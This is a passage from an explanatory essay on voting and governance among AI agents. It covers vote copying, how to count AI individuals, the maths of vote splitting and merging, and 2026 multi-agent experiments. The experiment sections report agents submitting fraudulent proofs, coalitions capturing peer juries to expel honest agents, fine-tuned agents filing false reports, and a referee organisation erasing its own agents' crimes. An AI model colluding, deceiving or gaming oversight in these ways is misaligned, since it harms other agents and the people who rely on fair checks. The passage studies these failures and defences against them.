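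Shulman and Bostrom also mention creating a large majority of digital minds that want to protect humans' interests. This safeguard would use copying to defend the existing order instead of restricting copying. They recognise that it may be wrong to engineer voters' preferences to secure their consent. The safeguard would also give whoever designs the new minds much the same advantage as the maker of voting-clones.

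People have raised several objections to this line of argument:

- Denying copies a vote has costs of its own. *Ideas wanted*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked how democracy could work among uploaded human minds. One reply to *Ideas wanted* warned that giving every instance a vote would create pressure to restrict copying, and that the alternative was a society in which most copies had no vote.
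- Equal votes may not suit minds that differ greatly. The same reply argued that equal rights make sense for humans because their abilities and needs are so similar, while uploaded minds could vary far more. Shulman and Bostrom partly agree that very different minds may deserve different treatment, but this doesn't help with exact copies of a human-like mind.
- Large numbers don't give any individual a stronger claim. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* points out that the paper defines its "super-beneficiaries" as individuals who turn resources into well-being unusually efficiently, but then includes rapid reproduction among the reasons to expect them. This is a fair criticism of the argument about resources. It has less force against the argument about voting, where the whole problem is that many equal claims add up.

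The argument also assumes that copies would vote alike. If they disagreed as much as the existing voters do, adding them would rarely change who won. But copies made to win a vote seem unlikely to disagree that much, since their maker would presumably choose a mind that shared its own views.

Bostrom and Shulman wrote in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that human norms will not always be appropriate for a society that includes digital minds. One vote per person may be one of those norms, since it works well partly because it is obvious how many people there are.

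### How many AI agents are there?

Counting digital minds is much harder. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that an exact copy might be a new person or just another instance of the same one. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), an expert survey, reports that its designers considered specifying how to tell one digital mind from another but struggled to find a suitable criterion.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review the main candidates for what counts as one AI individual:

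- The *model* is the mathematical function that its trained weights define.
- A *physical instance* is a piece of hardware running the model.
- A *virtual instance* is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware.
- A *thread* is a whole conversation, even if it passes from one model to another.
- A *persona* is a character that a model adopts, such as a helpful assistant.

Hardware is a poor basis for counting agents, because a single conversation may move between servers in different cities. *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors* (Shiller, 2025) adds that clusters of chips often interweave the computations for many conversations. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours threads, since a user seems to deal with one partner throughout a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin think virtual instances are a stronger candidate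 than threads, and also find two views based on personas promising.

The number of voters can depend heavily on what counts as one voter. Suppose an operator holds 100 conversations with one model, using the same persona in each, and moves them all to another model halfway through. Counting personas gives one voter, counting models gives two, and counting conversations gives 100.

| What counts as one voter | Number of voters |
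|---|---|
| A model | 2 |
| A persona of a particular model | 2 |
| A thread | 100 |
| A virtual instance | 200, of which 100 exist at a time |

The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that any individual lasts through a conversation, because the steps in which a model produces successive pieces of text share little beyond the transcript and the model's weights. Beckmann and Butlin reply that each step also draws on stored results from earlier ones. In Llama 3 70B, the 101st step has 64,000 separate channels to earlier results, which give the conversation much more continuity than the transcript alone does. If they are right, treating a conversation as one lasting voter at least makes sense.

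Conversations aren't a good unit for a voting rule, because anyone can create another voter by opening another conversation. Models are harder to multiply, but an operator could make a slightly altered version and claim a second vote. Giving each model one vote would also leave X and Y with a single vote between them if they used the same model, even if they had given their agents opposite instructions.

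*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) discusses measuring computation instead of counting individuals, which avoids having to identify them. If votes were proportional to computation, two copies that each did half the work would together have no more votes than the original. But an operator could still gain votes by buying more hardware.

How people draw these boundaries may affect how agents vote as well as how many votes they have. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) cites work by Douglas and colleagues showing that how an AI system's identity is framed can influence its behaviour. An agent that regards every copy of its model as itself might be more willing to vote with them.

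*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of identity for legal purposes. *Thin identity* connects each action to a responsible human, and *thick identity* distinguishes agents that have their own stable goals. In the paper's opening story, an AI assistant makes 17 copies of itself to improve a home internet connection, and it is unclear whether the result is one agent or 18. If all 18 voted, thin identity would be enough to trace the votes to one household. It wouldn't show whether the copies were pursuing the same goal, which also matters if agents act in ways their owners neither ordered nor noticed.

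Arbel and colleagues propose an "Algorithmic Corporation", a legal entity that humans own and AI agents run. Every official action would need the corporation's digital certificate. The agents in charge would have reason to share control only with agents that had the same goals, because others might waste the corporation's money and computing power. Each corporation should therefore come to act as a single agent, however many copies it contained. A voting pool could then count corporations, which would be more stable than instances. But if each corporation had one vote, an owner who could set up several could multiply votes in the same way as X.

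## What happens when an agent splits its votes among several identities?

Some voting rules fix each owner's total weight, so an owner gains no votes by setting up extra voters. A shareholder with 400 shares has 400 votes, whether they are in one account or ten. An operator under such a rule can still divide its votes among several identities that seem to belong to different parties, which researchers call *false-name manipulation*. Unlike copying, this leaves the operator's weight, the total weight and the quota unchanged.

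When an agent splits its votes among several identities, their combined power index may differ from the agent's original index. Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014), in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, describe such splits as "virtually impossible to detect in open anonymous environments". Splits can also happen openly, as when a political party divides in two before an election and its supporters divide with it.

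### How a split changes the index

Suppose a release needs all nine votes. In [9; 4, 3, 2], all three operators must agree, so each has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/3. If X divides its four votes equally between two identities, the game becomes [9; 2, 2, 3, 2]. All four identities must now agree, so each has an index of 1/4, and X's combined index rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

With a quota of five, the same split leaves X's total index unchanged at 1/3. In [5; 2, 2, 3, 2], Y can win with any one of the other identities, while all three of them must combine to win without Y. Y is pivotal when it joins second or third, so its index is 1/2, and each of the others has 1/6. The split has raised Y's index and lowered Z's, although neither of them did anything.

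A split can also lower an agent's total power. If X has added one copy, the game is [6; 5, 3, 2], and X is a veto player with an index of 2/3. If X then splits its five votes into three and two, its identities have the same weights as Y and Z. The two pairs therefore have equal power, and X's total falls to 1/2.

| Game before the split | X's split | X's Shapley–Shubik index | X's normalised Penrose–Banzhaf index | X's raw Penrose–Banzhaf index |
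|---|---|---|---|---|
| [9; 4, 3, 2] | 2 + 2 | 1/3 → 1/2 | 1/3 → 1/2 | 1/4 → 1/4 |
| [5; 4, 3, 2] | 2 + 2 | 1/3 → 1/3 | 1/3 → 1/3 | 1/2 → 1/2 |
| [6; 5, 3, 2] | 3 + 2 | 2/3 → 1/2 | 3/5 → 1/2 | 3/4 → 3/4 |

The total raw index is the same in every row. Rey and Rothe (2018) point out in *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time* that this is true of any split into two.

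### Why the operator's control stays the same

If X's identities vote together, none of these splits changes what X can force. Every group of operators casts as many votes as before, against the same quota, so the same groups can pass or block proposals. Under unanimity, X can block any release but pass none alone, whether it has one identity or two. In the game with a quota of six, X still has its veto after the split.

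The index changes because it treats the identities as separate voters. Under unanimity, the last voter to join is pivotal. X comes last in a third of the orderings of three operators, but after the split, one of its identities comes last in half of the orderings of four identities. Every release still needs X's consent, as it did before the split. With a quota of six, the index falls because it counts coalitions in which X's identities take opposite sides. For example, it counts X's three-vote identity joining Y to pass a release that X's other identity opposes, which won't happen if X controls both identities.

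The same list of identities can therefore conceal very different distributions of control. Consider [5; 3, 2, 2, 2]:

- If the four identities have different owners, the largest has an index of 1/2 and the others have 1/6 each.
- If one owner has two of the two-vote identities, the owners are playing [5; 4, 3, 2], and all three have equal power.
- If one owner has the three-vote identity and a two-vote identity, the game is [5; 5, 2, 2], and that owner is a dictator.

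An auditor who calculated the index from the list would get the same numbers in all three cases and miss the dictator. Splitting can hide an operator's control over the vote, though it does not increase that control.

### How much can the index change?

Aziz and colleagues proved limits on how much a voter can change each index by splitting into two identities. If there are n voters before the split, the identities' combined Shapley–Shubik index is between 2/(n + 1) and 2n/(n + 1) times the voter's original index. With three voters, that is between half and one and a half times the original.

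Both limits can be reached in [8; 4, 3, 2], where all three operators must agree and each has an index of 1/3. If X splits its votes into two and two, all four identities must agree, and X's total rises to 1/2. If Z splits its votes into one and one, a release needs only one of Z's identities, and Z's total falls to 1/6. If Y splits its votes into two and one, the one-vote identity is a dummy and Y's total stays at 1/3.

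For the normalised Penrose–Banzhaf index, the total after a split is at most twice the original and at least 1/n of it. The proof of the upper limit counts swings. Take any losing coalition of the other voters that would win if the original voter joined. What happens after the split depends on how many more votes the coalition needs:

- If either identity has enough votes, each is pivotal when it joins without the other.
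- If only the larger identity has enough, it is pivotal whether or not the smaller one has already joined.
- If the coalition needs both identities, each is pivotal when it joins after the other.

In every case, two swings replace one, so splitting doubles the voter's swings. It also adds a voter, which doubles the number of coalitions, so the identities' combined raw index equals the voter's original raw index. The normalised index divides by the total swings of all voters. The other voters have at least as many swings as before, so splitting can at most double the voter's share.

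All three cases occur when X splits its five votes into three and two in [6; 5, 3, 2]. Y and Z together need one more vote, Y alone needs three, and Z alone needs four. X therefore has three swings before the split and six after it.

A split can greatly reduce the normalised index, though it is unclear whether it can ever do so by the full factor of n. In an example based on a family of games from Aziz and colleagues, one voter has 200 votes, 99 others have one vote each, and the quota is 150. The large voter is a dictator with an index of 1. If it splits into two identities with 100 votes each, their combined normalised index is only about 0.20, yet their owner can still pass or block any proposal.

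Splitting may also move the two indices in opposite directions. In [5; 2, 1, 1, 1, 1], if the two-vote voter splits into two identities, there are six equal voters, and the two identities together hold 1/3 of the power by either index. The voter's Shapley–Shubik index falls from 2/5 to 1/3, while its normalised Penrose–Banzhaf index rises from 5/17 (about 0.29) to 1/3.

Splitting into more identities can be worse than splitting into two. In [6; 5, 5], each voter has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/2. If one voter splits its votes between two identities, in any proportion, its total falls to 1/3, because the other voter needs only one of the identities to win, while the two identities can't reach the quota together. If it splits into five identities with one vote each, its total falls to 1/6.

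Splitting into three or more identities can also change the total raw index. In [5; 4, 3, 2], dividing X into four single votes raises its total from 1/2 to 3/4, while dividing Y into three single votes lowers its total from 1/2 to 3/8. Each total is the sum of the chances that each identity would be pivotal if it voted independently. If X casts its four votes together, the chance that they decide the result is still 1/2.

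### A limit on any number of splits

*Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* proves that however the voters with more than one vote divide their votes, their total Shapley–Shubik index can't exceed twice their total share of the votes. This holds for any number of splits by any number of voters. If these voters have 20% of the votes, they can have at most 40% of the power.

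Within this limit, a split can still greatly increase a large voter's index. Suppose one voter has 100 votes, 100 others have one vote each, and a proposal needs every vote to pass. The large voter's index is 1/101. If it splits into 100 voters with one vote each, their combined index is 1/2, which equals its share of the votes. A sole large voter can always get its proportional share by splitting into single votes, and no other split can give it more than twice that share.

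The limit applies to the large voters as a group. One of them may have a share of the power much more than twice its share of the votes. In [103; 100, 2, 1], for example, the voter with two votes has 2% of the votes but a third of the power. In the pool run by X, Y and Z, every operator is large, so the limit gives no information. It is more useful in a pool with many independent single-vote agents.

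The Penrose–Banzhaf index has no finite limit of this kind, because a small bloc among many single voters can have nearly all the power.

*Worst-case Bounds* also conjectures that splitting can't reduce the large voters' total Shapley–Shubik index below half its original value. A computer search of 1.2 billion combinations of small games and splits found no exception. An individual large voter can lose much more than half of its index, as the five-way split in [6; 5, 5] shows.

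### How often does splitting help?

Aziz and colleagues also tested splits on randomly generated games with 5 to 24 voters. The average weight was 200, and the quota was drawn uniformly between zero and the total weight. In each game, a program tried every way of dividing one voter's weight into two whole numbers.

In more than 95.5% of games, at least one split raised the voter's Shapley–Shubik index, and in more than 92.5%, at least one raised its normalised Penrose–Banzhaf index. But most individual splits lowered the voter's index. Fewer than 40% raised the Shapley–Shubik index, and typically about 40% raised the Penrose–Banzhaf index. An operator that splits its votes at random will therefore probably lower its index, but it can nearly always find a split that raises the index if it calculates the effects first.

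These rates may not apply to a small pool with a majority quota. About half the random games had quotas below half the total weight, which a designer would normally avoid. Voters in those games also had much larger weights than the operators in the nine-agent pool, so they had many more ways to split. In [5; 4, 3, 2], no operator can change its Shapley–Shubik index by splitting in two. X can raise its index from 1/3 to 2/5, but only by splitting into four single votes.

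### Merging and annexation

Voters can also combine their votes. Aziz and Paterson (2009), in *False name manipulations in weighted voting games*, distinguish two ways. In *merging*, voters form a bloc and compare its index with the sum of their previous indices. In *annexation*, one voter takes another's votes and compares its new index with its previous one.

Combining the same two voters can therefore reduce their total power if they merge but increase the annexer's power if one annexes the other. Under unanimity, Y and Z have a combined Shapley–Shubik index of 2/3 as separate voters but only 1/2 after merging. If Y annexes Z instead, Y's own index rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

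Merging reverses the arithmetic of splitting, but it can change who controls the decision. If Y and Z were independent in [5; 4, 3, 2] and now always vote together, they can pass any release, and X loses all its power. Creating false identities doesn't change who controls the decision, because the same agent controls the votes before and after the split.

Felsenthal and Machover proved that annexation never lowers the annexing voter's Shapley–Shubik index. But it can lower that voter's normalised Penrose–Banzhaf index, an effect they called the *bloc paradox*. This happens in their earlier example, [11; 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], when the largest voter absorbs a voter with one vote.

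With the normalised index, annexing a smaller voter can even be better than annexing a larger one. Aziz and Paterson call this the *annexation non-monotonicity paradox*. In [9; 3, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1], suppose a voter with three votes can annex either the other three-vote voter, which gives [9; 6, 2, 1, 1, 1], or the two-vote voter, which gives [9; 5, 3, 1, 1, 1].

| Measure, after annexation | Annexing three votes | Annexing two votes |
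|---|---|---|
| The annexing voter's swings | 8 | 7 |
| All voters' swings | 20 | 17 |
| Normalised Penrose–Banzhaf index | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Raw Penrose–Banzhaf index | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Annexing the larger voter gives the annexing voter more swings, but it also leaves the other voters with 12 swings instead of 10, so the annexing voter has a smaller share of the total.

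Neither paradox can occur with the raw index. When two voters combine, their new raw index is the sum of their old ones, so annexing another voter can't reduce it, and annexing a more powerful voter always adds more than annexing a weaker one. Both paradoxes are further reasons not to use the normalised index to measure control.

### Is a beneficial split hard to find?

Aziz and colleagues proved that determining whether a voter can gain power by splitting its votes is *NP-hard* under both the Shapley–Shubik index and the normalised Penrose–Banzhaf index. A fast method that worked for every game would therefore also provide fast methods for a large class of problems that computer scientists believe have none.

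The proof uses one of these, the *partition problem*, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can form two groups with equal sums. For the Penrose–Banzhaf index, the proof turns such a list into a voting game as follows:

1. Multiply each number by eight and use the results as the weights of the other voters.
2. Give the manipulating voter two votes.
3. Set the quota at half of the other voters' total weight, plus two.

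The manipulating voter is pivotal only if some group of the other voters holds exactly half of the others' total weight. If no such group exists, the voter is a dummy, and so are any identities it creates. If one does exist, splitting into two identities with one vote each raises the voter's normalised index. A method that could always determine whether a beneficial split exists would therefore also solve the partition problem.

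Rey and Rothe later showed that the problem is even harder. For a fixed number of identities, it is PP-complete for the Shapley–Shubik index, and also for the raw Penrose–Banzhaf index if there are at least three identities. If the voter can choose any number of identities, the problem is PP-hard and no harder than NP^PP. The exact difficulty of this second case was still open in *Control by Deleting Players from Weighted Voting Games Is NP^PP-Complete*.

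These results, like those on adding players, offer weak protection because they concern the worst case. X has only four ways to split its four votes: 3 + 1, 2 + 2, 2 + 1 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. Even a voter with 100 votes has only 50 ways to divide them between two identities. For each split, dynamic programming or sampling can calculate the index accurately enough to reveal any substantial gain. A simple search found a beneficial split in most of the random games.

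*Control by Deleting Players* accepts that NP-hardness gives little protection in practice, because modern solvers handle many NP-hard problems well, but argues that NP^PP-hard problems are completely out of their reach. However, NP^PP-hardness also concerns exact answers in the worst case, and an operator only needs to find one good split.

Aziz and Paterson suggest discouraging manipulation by using large or fractional weights. Larger weights would slow an exact search, but they wouldn't prevent sampling. They would also make it harder for other members of the pool to check the index.

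### When does the change matter?

When one operator directs all its identities in a yes-or-no vote on a release, splitting its votes among them can change its power index but not its influence on the result, because the index is calculated as if each identity voted independently. The change can still matter if rewards, bargaining or the voting procedure depend on the number of identities, or if the identities stop voting together.

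Operators have the clearest reason to split when their reward depends on the index. Suppose the pool requires unanimity and divides 90 hours of computing time according to the Shapley–Shubik index. Each operator would get 30 hours. If X splits in two, it gets 45 hours, and Y and Z get 22.5 each. Y and Z then have the same reason to split. If everyone divides into single votes, each of the nine identities gets ten hours, so X gets 40, Y gets 30 and Z gets 20, which is ten fewer than Z would get if nobody had split.

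Markets for machine-learning data face a similar problem. In *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) studied sellers who submit copies of their data under false identities. They proved that the Shapley value, the general form of the Shapley–Shubik index, can reward this even though the copies add nothing useful. Suppose two sellers have identical data, and a buyer offers 90 hours of computing time for it. Each seller gets 45 hours. If one submits the data again under a second name, the Shapley value splits the hours equally among three identities, and that seller gets 60 hours.

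Allocating hours by the raw Banzhaf value would remove the gain in this example. Each of the three identities would get 22.5 hours, so the seller with two would still get 45, but the allocations would total only 67.5 hours. If the buyer scaled them up to distribute all 90, the seller with two identities would again get 60. Here, a rule that always distributes the whole reward encourages false identities.

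*Worst-case Bounds* makes a similar distinction for bargaining. It accepts that splitting may not affect a voter's influence if the parts still vote as a bloc, but argues that it can help the voter extract payments or other favours. Under unanimity, X could pose as two parties and demand a separate concession for each one's consent. This works only while Y and Z believe the identities are independent. If they know X controls both, they face one operator that can block a release, as before.

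X might also lose some influence by hiding that it controls both. Two identities that always vote together would eventually look suspicious, but each time they vote differently, X gives up part of its weight on that vote.

An agent's number of identities can also affect its role in the procedure. If the pool draws the proposer at random from its identities, splitting in two raises X's chance of being drawn from a third to a half. Being the proposer can be valuable, as in Ali's bargaining games, where the other representatives could veto an offer but not make one. Splitting can similarly help X get committee seats if each identity is eligible for one. If each new identity also gets a full vote, the operator is copying the agent rather than splitting its votes.

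A rule that requires approval from different voters is especially vulnerable to vote splitting. Suppose X has five votes in [5; 5, 2, 2], but a release also needs approval from at least two identities. With one identity, X needs Y or Z to agree. If X splits its votes into three and two, it can pass a release alone, because the rule counts identities as well as votes. The same problem could arise at a company like the start-up that Manji studied, where an account other than the author's had to approve each change. Anyone with two accounts could write a change with one and approve it with the other.

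The change in the index can also reflect a real loss of control if the identities stop voting together. X might give its agents different instructions, or an attacker might compromise one of them. In [6; 3, 2, 3, 2], Y could then pass a release with only X's three-vote agent, even if X's other agent and Z opposed it. X would lose the veto it had when all five of its votes were cast together.

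## What has happened when AI agents were given votes?

In 2026, several research groups let simulated AI agents judge one another, expel one another and pass laws. The experiments show whether agents use the control a voting rule gives them. In these experiments, a coalition may also be able to vote its opponents out of the pool, a possibility the model has so far left out.

### Juries that can expel agents

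Some of the 100 agents in Google DeepMind's earlier experiment objected to cheating but, as Clark notes, had no tools to stop it. DeepMind's *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, posted on 4 December 2026, describes a system that gave agents such tools. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries*, 100 agents, most running Gemini 4 models, worked on 71 formal mathematical conjectures, and juries decided which agents to sanction. DeepMind ran more than 200 simulations under 37 conditions.

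Without the governance tools, 44% to 50% of all proofs were fraudulent. With them, the agents retracted every fraudulent proof, expelled every offender, and sanctioned no honest agents. Nobody had specifically told the agents to monitor one another.

When about half the agents were dishonest and coordinated, they could take over juries of their peers and use them to expel honest agents.

Simple arithmetic shows why a bloc doesn't need a majority of the pool to win some cases. Suppose each jury is a random draw from a large pool and a simple majority of jurors decides. If the bloc's share of the pool is w, it holds a majority on a five-member jury with probability:

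10w³(1 − w)² + 5w⁴(1 − w) + w⁵

The three terms are the chances that the bloc gets exactly three, four or five seats. For a bloc with 30% of the pool, they add up to about 16%.

| Bloc's share of the pool | 5 jurors | 11 jurors | 25 jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.03% | almost never |
| 30% | 16% | 8% | 2% |
| 40% | 32% | 25% | 15% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 75% | 85% |

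Larger juries help whichever side has more agents in the pool. Enlarging a jury protects honest agents well against a bloc of 30%, makes no difference against one of 50%, and hurts them against one of 60%. Small juries can be vulnerable long before a bloc reaches half the pool. For example, a bloc of 40% controls almost a third of five-member juries.

A bloc can also repeat false accusations until it gets a favourable jury. If a bloc with 30% of the pool brings ten false accusations and each goes to a new five-member jury, it has an 83% chance of winning at least one. With eleven-member juries, the chance is still 56%. False accusations therefore need to carry a penalty for the accuser.

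Each expulsion makes the next one easier. If 50 dishonest agents face 50 honest ones, the bloc controls half of the five-member juries. Once it has expelled ten honest agents, it makes up 56% of the pool and controls 60% of juries, rising to 79% after 25 expulsions. The process can also favour the honest agents if they win the early cases, so when the sides are evenly matched, a few lucky draws could decide which one ends up in control.

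Juries can also fail without being captured, because honest jurors make mistakes. If a bloc with 30% of the pool always votes to acquit its members, and the other jurors are each right 90% of the time independently, a five-member jury convicts a guilty member 73% of the time, compared with 84% if the honest jurors were always right. DeepMind's jurors had an advantage because software can check whether a formal proof is valid. Jurors deciding whether a software release was reckless would usually have weaker evidence.

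### Independent and "police" juries

DeepMind also tested independent juries and designated "police" juries. EconoTimes reports that both resisted takeovers better than peer juries, but doesn't explain how either kind was chosen or give figures for the difference. The 37 conditions averaged only about half a dozen simulations each, so a small difference between kinds of jury would be hard to interpret.

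For a jury of a given size, the bloc's chance of control depends on its share of the eligible jurors. If half of the pool is dishonest but only 10% of the eligible jurors are, the bloc controls 0.9% of five-member juries. Juror independence can keep this share low if the jurors come from outside the pool or the bloc can't recruit them.

Designating a police force doesn't automatically reduce the bloc's share. If someone picks 11 officers at random from a pool in which the bloc has 30%, the bloc has an 8% chance of getting a majority, the same as for a single jury of 11. But with a new jury for each case, the bloc would control only about 8% of cases, whereas a police force with a bloc majority would decide every case until someone replaced it. Police juries are therefore an improvement only if whoever appoints them can tell which agents to trust. In that case, the appointer has considerable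 control over the outcome without casting a vote.

X, Y and Z no longer have equal power on random juries, just as they don't on committees of two operators. There are 84 possible juries of three agents. X has a majority on 34 of them (40%), Y on 19 (23%) and Z on 7 (8%). The remaining 24 have one agent from each operator. X's extra agents make it about five times as likely as Z to control a jury.

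### Voting on who stays

If any majority can expel members, a balanced pool may not stay balanced. Suppose two of the three operators in [5; 4, 3, 2] vote together to expel the third, and the quota then falls to a majority of the remaining agents. If X and Y expel Z, X has four of the seven remaining votes. If X and Z expel Y, X has four of six, and if Y and Z expel X, Y has three of five. In each case, the larger remaining operator becomes a dictator and the smaller one a dummy.

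An operator that thinks one step ahead should therefore refuse to join an expulsion as the smaller partner. Every pair has a smaller partner, so no expulsion should pass. If the quota stays at five, the smaller partner is safer, because neither remaining operator can pass anything without the other.

Agents in one experiment were reluctant to expel anyone, even when doing so would have helped most of them. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, had groups of five language-model agents share a simulated fishery for up to 12 rounds. The agents could propose laws, written as short computer programs, to cap catches, move money between agents or exile a member. Software previewed each law's effects by testing it on a copy of the fishery. The agents then decided by majority vote whether to enact the law, so any three of the five controlled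 the outcome.

When fish were plentiful, 75% of groups that could make laws survived all 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of groups that couldn't. With only 40 runs of each kind, this difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for testing several outcomes. When the lake could not feed everyone, 2.5% of groups that could make laws survived without anyone starving, and none of the other groups did.

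In that harshest version, a full lake could eventually sustain a catch of 28 units per round. Each agent needed seven, so the catch could support four agents but not five. The agents understood that exile was an option and often proposed it. Across all versions of the game, laws whose previews named a victim made up 16.9% of proposals, but only 1.6% of them passed, compared with 35.4% of proposed catch limits.

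Many of the exile laws were also more drastic than a full lake required. In the harshest version, 118 proposed laws named victims, and 91 of those would have removed at least two agents. Only one of the 91 passed. Agents voted for laws that would have removed them 6% of the time and for laws that would have spared them 18% of the time. If those votes were independent, a law removing two agents would pass about 1.6% of the time. The three agents it spared could have passed it by themselves, but having enough votes clearly didn't guarantee that they would.

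Rehm also tried giving one agent the power to enact laws alone. This dictator enacted every exile law that reached it, but only 15% of groups survived without starvation. Having agents reason at length before proposing and voting raised survival to 27.5%. So did starting with a well-stocked treasury, which let groups redistribute money instead of exiling members. Groups with a dictator enacted slightly fewer laws than groups that voted, which may partly explain their limited success. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of concentrating power.

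### Control over what voters see

Whoever prepares the ballot can change the result without a vote. Rehm took one law from a simulation and showed versions of it to agents from eight models. The law was approved on 8.3% of ballots when the preview showed that a named agent would be exiled immediately, and on 54.7% when the exile would happen only in a later round, so the preview showed no victim. If five agents voted independently at these rates, the law would pass 0.5% of the time with the immediate exile and 59% of the time with the delayed one.

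When the exile was deferred, about two-thirds of the voters mentioned it in their explanations, so failing to notice it doesn't fully explain their approval. Showing them the full program instead of a summary made them mention it more often, but they still approved the deferred version about eight times as often as the immediate one. Telling them in words which agent the law would eventually remove lowered approval only to 32.6%.

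Agents looked after their own interests when they could see how a decision would affect them. Qwen 3.5 122B approved its own proposed law 85% of the time when the preview named another agent as the victim, but only 3% of the time when it named Qwen itself. One extra sentence in the prompt could change how agents weighed their own interests. Under severe scarcity, a note about duty to the community raised the rate at which agents accepted their own removal to 91%, while a note telling them to act in their own interest left it at 2.5%.

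An operator that can add a sentence to every agent's prompt may therefore be able to decide a vote that looks like a free choice by five separate agents.

Another result may help explain why DeepMind's agents expelled cheats while Rehm's rarely exiled anyone. Rehm's voters' approval for exiling another agent fell by 28 percentage points when they were told that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, compared with 10 points when they were told that the exiled agent would not survive. The agents facing exile in Rehm's fishery had usually done nothing wrong, whereas DeepMind's fraudulent provers had broken a rule.

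The fishery experiment used only groups of five, all voting by majority. Rehm acknowledges that other thresholds, larger groups, private ballots or control over the agenda might change the results.

### When one report is enough

Agents were much more willing to remove one another when a single report was enough. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) began with a rule that expelled an agent as soon as anyone reported it. In effect, expulsion had a quota of one, so any agent could remove any other.

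They ran this rule in three simulated environments. Agents marketed products on social media in one, competed to answer chatbot users' questions in another, and shared a fishery in the third. Half of the agents were "bad". Some of these had been fine-tuned on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice and insecure computer code, and others were told to win at all costs. Groups had between 4 and 64 agents.

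The fine-tuned bad agents misused the reporting system although nobody had trained them to. In the marketing and chatbot environments, they filed many false reports against competitors, and good agents were expelled almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, most of their reports were accurate, probably because removing an agent that overfished helped everyone else, including the agent that reported it. When the bad agents in the fishery were told to win at all costs, they reported so indiscriminately that the group collapsed within three rounds.

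Ye and Steinhardt then tried four improvements:

- *Checked* has a small language model examine each report before anyone is expelled.
- *Backfire* also expels the reporter if the check finds that the report was false.
- *RepVote* gives each agent's reports a weight based on its record, and checks a target only when the reports against it have enough combined weight.
- *EscRepVote* works like RepVote but reduces an agent's weight by more with each false report.

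The last two resemble weighted voting games, except that reaching the quota triggers a check instead of an expulsion. The language model that does the checking is therefore a veto player. Under RepVote, an agent that has filed v valid reports and f false ones has the weight:

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

A new agent's weight equals the quota of 2/3, so its report alone triggers a check. EscRepVote replaces f with a penalty that grows with each false report. If the first counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9, an agent's weight falls quickly.

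| False reports already filed, with no valid ones | RepVote weight | Reports needed for a check | EscRepVote weight | Reports needed for a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.17 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.10 | 7 |

Under RepVote, an agent can keep much of its weight by mixing false reports with valid ones. EscRepVote prevents this by requiring more valid reports to offset each new false report than the last.

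Ye and Steinhardt scored each rule by how well it removed bad agents without removing good ones. A score of 1 means the rule did no better than removing agents at random. The table gives the scores when the bad agents were fine-tuned.

| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any report expels | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
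| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent. Backfire was sometimes the best rule, but with fine-tuned chatbots it did worse than chance because it expelled good agents for honest mistakes.

The main untested weakness is that an agent with a bad record could return as a copy under another name. This couldn't happen in the groups tested, because they were closed. In an open pool, the copy would enter as a new agent with a weight of 2/3, enough to trigger a check on its own. Ye and Steinhardt leave changing populations to future work.

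An agent's reputation can also determine how much its vote counts. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes a protocol for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. The agents exchange arguments about each contribution, then hold a reputation-weighted vote on whether to accept it. The study tested the protocol in a simulation with seven types of agent and two kinds of adverse conditions. tokenfeed's *ai agents get a constitution before they need one* reports that the protocol degraded about three times more slowly than majority voting.

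Such a result depends heavily on how the designers define the types of agent. Discussion before a vote also has a drawback if agents tend to agree with whatever others have said, a tendency tokenfeed lists among the problems the protocol is meant to address. Hiding the votes wouldn't fully solve this, because agents could still infer the likely majority from the discussion.

### A referee that cheats

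Every rule so far relies on someone to count the votes and enforce the result. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tested what happens when that party cheats. They built a simulated town in which ten agents, all running a Grok model, could work, talk, vote and commit crimes such as theft and arson. The agents belonged to three organisations, with three agents in A, three in B and four in C.

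In one version, C ran the town's central computer. It blocked crimes, kept the only log and judged every complaint. In the other, each organisation ran its own checks on a shared record of signed actions. An agent's action went ahead only if every organisation except its own accepted it.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran both versions with C acting honestly and with C cheating. When C cheated, software let crimes by C's agents through, erased them from C's log and filed false reports against agents of A and B. Each version ran five times.

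| Version | Crimes by C's agents | False reports upheld | Crimes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central, C honest | 0 | none filed | 69 |
| Central, C cheating | 71 | 55 of 55 | 6 |
| Shared record, C honest | 0 | none filed | 88 |
| Shared record, C cheating | 0 | 0 of 55 | 129 |

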